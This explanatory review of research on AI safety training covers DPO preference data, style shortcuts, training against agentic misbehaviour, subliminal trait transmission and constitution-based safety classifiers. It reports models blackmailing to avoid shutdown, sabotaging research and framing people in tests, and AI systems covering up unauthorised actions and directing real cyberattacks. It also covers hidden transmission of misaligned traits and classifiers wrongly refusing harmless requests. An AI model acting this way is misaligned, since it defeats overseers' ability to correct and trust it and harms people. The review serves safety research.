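The experiments used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model was fine-tuned on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples, then trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. The prompts for the safety experiments came from SafeRLHF, a collection in which people had compared answers from several versions of the Alpaca model, so even the "human" pairs were machine-written text with human labels.

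To test safety, the researchers gave each model 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of requests that an assistant should refuse. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 5 counted as harmful. A second, cruder measure counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. The table averages each measure over the six models, and lower figures are better.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Harmful, according to GPT-4o | No stock refusal phrase |
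|---|---|---|---|
| People's choice in SafeRLHF | The model's own | 57% | 86% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 63% |
| People's choice in SafeRLHF | The answer people rejected | 26% | 74% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 36% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 54% |

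A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the fourth, sixth and seventh rows. Training on a model's own answers gave the safest result for all six models, as rated by GPT-4o. This fits Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that a small Qwen model learned most from its own text.

Wang and colleagues emphasise how badly the stronger models' answers worked, but the answers that people had preferred did just as badly when paired with the model's own answers. The first and fifth rows have the same preferred answers and differ only in the rejected ones, yet the harmful share was 57 per cent in one and 26 per cent in the other, so the quality of the preferred answers cannot explain the difference.

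On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods' average scores were within two percentage points of each other for every model. But these scores came from separate training runs on general prompts, so they do not show whether the safest models kept their abilities, or whether they also refused harmless requests.

### When style gives the answer away

Wang and colleagues argue that the models learned style instead of safety. GPT-4o's writing differs from a small model's in many ways, so if every preferred answer comes from GPT-4o, a model can distinguish the good answers from the bad ones without learning anything about harm.

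The DPO formula shows why this blocks further learning. Let $m$ be the expression inside $\sigma$, which measures how strongly the model being trained favours the preferred answer. The penalty for a pair is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, and the strength with which that pair pushes on the model is

$$\left|\frac{d}{dm}\bigl(-\ln\sigma(m)\bigr)\right| = 1-\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start, $m$ is 0, so the strength is 0.5. If imitating GPT-4o's phrasing raises $m$ to 5, the strength falls to 0.007, and the model being trained learns almost nothing more from the pair about the content of the answers. When both answers come from the same model, their style is similar, so the model being trained has to learn from their other differences.

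The training records fit this account. The penalty fell almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but fell slowly with the model's own answers. A simple classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the small models' almost perfectly. The safest models came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Pairs that were very hard to separate produced less safe models, presumably because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

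The researchers could not identify which features of style were responsible. They examined a set-up that paired people's preferred answers with the model's own, and 51 per cent of answers to the test requests were harmful. The share was 49 per cent after they matched the paired answers for length, 60 per cent after they removed stray formatting, and 53 per cent after they matched the paired answers for relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test requests, all three differences could be due to chance.

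Wrong labels are another possible cause. In the first three rows of the table, nobody checked that the outside answer was safer. The small models had already had some safety training, so they must sometimes have refused a request that the outside answer helped with. Preferring the outside answer in such a pair teaches a model to stop refusing. This would explain why GPT-4o's answers did much less damage as part of the eleven-model pool, where a reward model judged each answer. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own. Its safety scores could help separate the two explanations, but they leave it out of their full list.

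They conclude that developers may not need expensive human data for safety. However, their best method depends on a reward model that they do not name. The method replaces the answers in the human-labelled pairs, but the reward model may still reflect some of the human judgement. A developer cannot work out how many human labels the method saves without knowing how that model was made.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks. For a single model, a result of 14 per cent on 100 requests has a margin of error of about 7 points. A second experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF gave similar results, but GPT-4o judged the answers in both. When refusals were instead counted by matching common phrases, the eleven-model pool was the safest, with a failure rate of 36 per cent against 54 per cent for the models' own answers. That method counts a refusal worded unusually as a failure, so GPT-4o's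 ratings are probably the better measure, but people would have to read the answers to confirm this.

### Advice, documents and stories

Harmful actions are harder to prevent than harmful answers, because a developer cannot list every situation in which an assistant might act. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools.

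The researchers first tried to fill the gap with training data similar to the test. Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts helped surprisingly little. The researchers then had Claude write new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant made the same decisions but discussed its ethical reasons, and training on them worked much better.

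In a third dataset, the user, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
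| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More cases like the test, with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

For each advice conversation, Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, most of the improvement disappeared (last row), so the benefit depended largely on a standard from outside the training data.

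The advice data also worked better on a separate automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the audit results. A developer who used only that method would still have most of the underlying problem, and the test would no longer reveal it.

Kutasov and colleagues also noticed that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a different name. They suspect that the model then fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. They therefore trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, none written to resemble the tests. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers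 don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

Variety helped even when it had no obvious connection to the problem. In some of the reinforcement learning conversations, the researchers added descriptions of tools the assistant never needed and made the background instructions more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

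### How far safety training carries over

Another Anthropic team is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

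The two accounts are compatible, since training on cases like the test generalised poorly. Lindsey's statement is the better guide to how reliable safety training is now. It is a judgement rather than an experiment, but it appeared seven months later, draws on newer models and mentions real incidents. *Teaching Claude Why* is more useful for choosing between kinds of data. Its experiments used smaller or older Claude models and fictional tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on those tests does not guarantee safety.

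Designing safety data can also be partly automated. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods and data for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each problem, worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, and improved results in simulated conversations designed to reveal misbehaviour. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

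This is strong evidence that people need not invent the training data for such problems. It is weaker evidence that human judgement is unnecessary, because the agents worked towards public benchmarks that already defined what counted as deception or flattery. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because they are measurable, and contrast them with safety tasks where people may miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

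### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Kutasov and colleagues often generated their data with Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that had misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests. Even so, the filtered and rewritten data improved behaviour. But removing visible faults from synthetic data may not always be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from generated data that does not mention it.

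In one experiment, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted of numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The model that generates the data is called the teacher, and the one that trains on it is the student. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the later version of the study, reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

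Harmful traits can spread the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, a kind of training known to cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. They had this teacher generate numbers and removed 34 with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of well-behaved teachers. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect. Even after the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of bad intentions, about 8 per cent of the students' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent in the control groups. A verifier that checks only the final answer would not have caught the problem.

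The trait spreads only if teacher and student start from the same model or from closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but other mismatched pairs mostly could not. Showing a model the data in its prompt also did not transfer the trait. The numbers therefore do not seem to contain a message that any model could read.

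Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. The argument is simplest when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, on some task. On unrelated prompts, its outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. The student then takes one step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs:

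$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta_T.$$

The overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's step changed those outputs, the student moves partly in the same direction and gets better at the teacher's task, even if that task was writing insecure code. If the two models had started with different parameters, the student's $J$ would differ from the teacher's, and the student could move away from the teacher.

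The theorem covers a single small step by a teacher whose parameters have changed, so it does not strictly apply to the owl-loving teacher, which had only received an instruction. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism is still unclear and that favourite animals are a simple trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA is a cheap method that leaves each original matrix of parameters $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction to it:

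$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank, $r$, sets the size of the two new matrices $B$ and $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The researchers repeated the number experiment with a Qwen model and a teacher that had a preference for wolves. Without training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training with LoRA, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared for every animal they tested. The effect also depended on the system prompt, a short text describing what the model is. When the student was trained with Qwen's usual system prompt and tested without it, the figure at rank 32 fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

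The title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates what their experiments show. They tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, but not misbehaviour. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The dependence on the system prompt is only partly reassuring, because a safety test that uses a different prompt from the one in training could miss a trait that appears when the model is in use.

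The simplest precaution is to generate data with a model from a different family, which should prevent most hidden transmission. But Wang and colleagues' safest models were trained on their own answers. Developers who want data from the same family should generate it with a version that has already passed safety tests and record which model produced each dataset.

### Rare harmful requests for safety classifiers

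Developers can also protect an assistant with a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. The most dangerous requests are rare, so there are few real examples to train on, and harmless requests far outnumber them. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. For every million requests, it will block 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. A training set for such a classifier therefore needs good harmless examples as much as harmful ones.

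*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind. Its developers finish a written constitution before generating any synthetic examples, then base the examples on it. The constitution divides each broad danger into narrow categories, so that rare risks get their own examples. It also lists legitimate reasons to discuss the same subjects, such as journalism, legal history and support for victims. The generator can then write harmless requests that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. Such requests address the weakness of the generated images of injuries, which mostly showed easy cases far from the decision boundary.

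*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares classifiers trained with and without synthetic harmless examples based on a constitution. Both sets of classifiers had the same pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness against attempts to bypass the classifiers by more than 40 per cent.

Harmless training examples help a classifier stop harmful requests because they affect where the developer can set the blocking threshold. A developer who will accept blocking 0.5 per cent of harmless requests has to set the threshold above the scores of the other 99.5 per cent. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the threshold has to be high, and many harmful requests will score below it. Once the classifier learns to give those questions low scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests without blocking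 more harmless ones.

In experiments they describe as preliminary, the same researchers were also able to reduce wrongful refusals by finding the kinds of harmless request that an earlier classifier tended to block, adding them to the constitution and retraining. A developer needs requests from real users to find these gaps in the constitution, because a generator that follows it will tend to miss whatever its writers did not think of.
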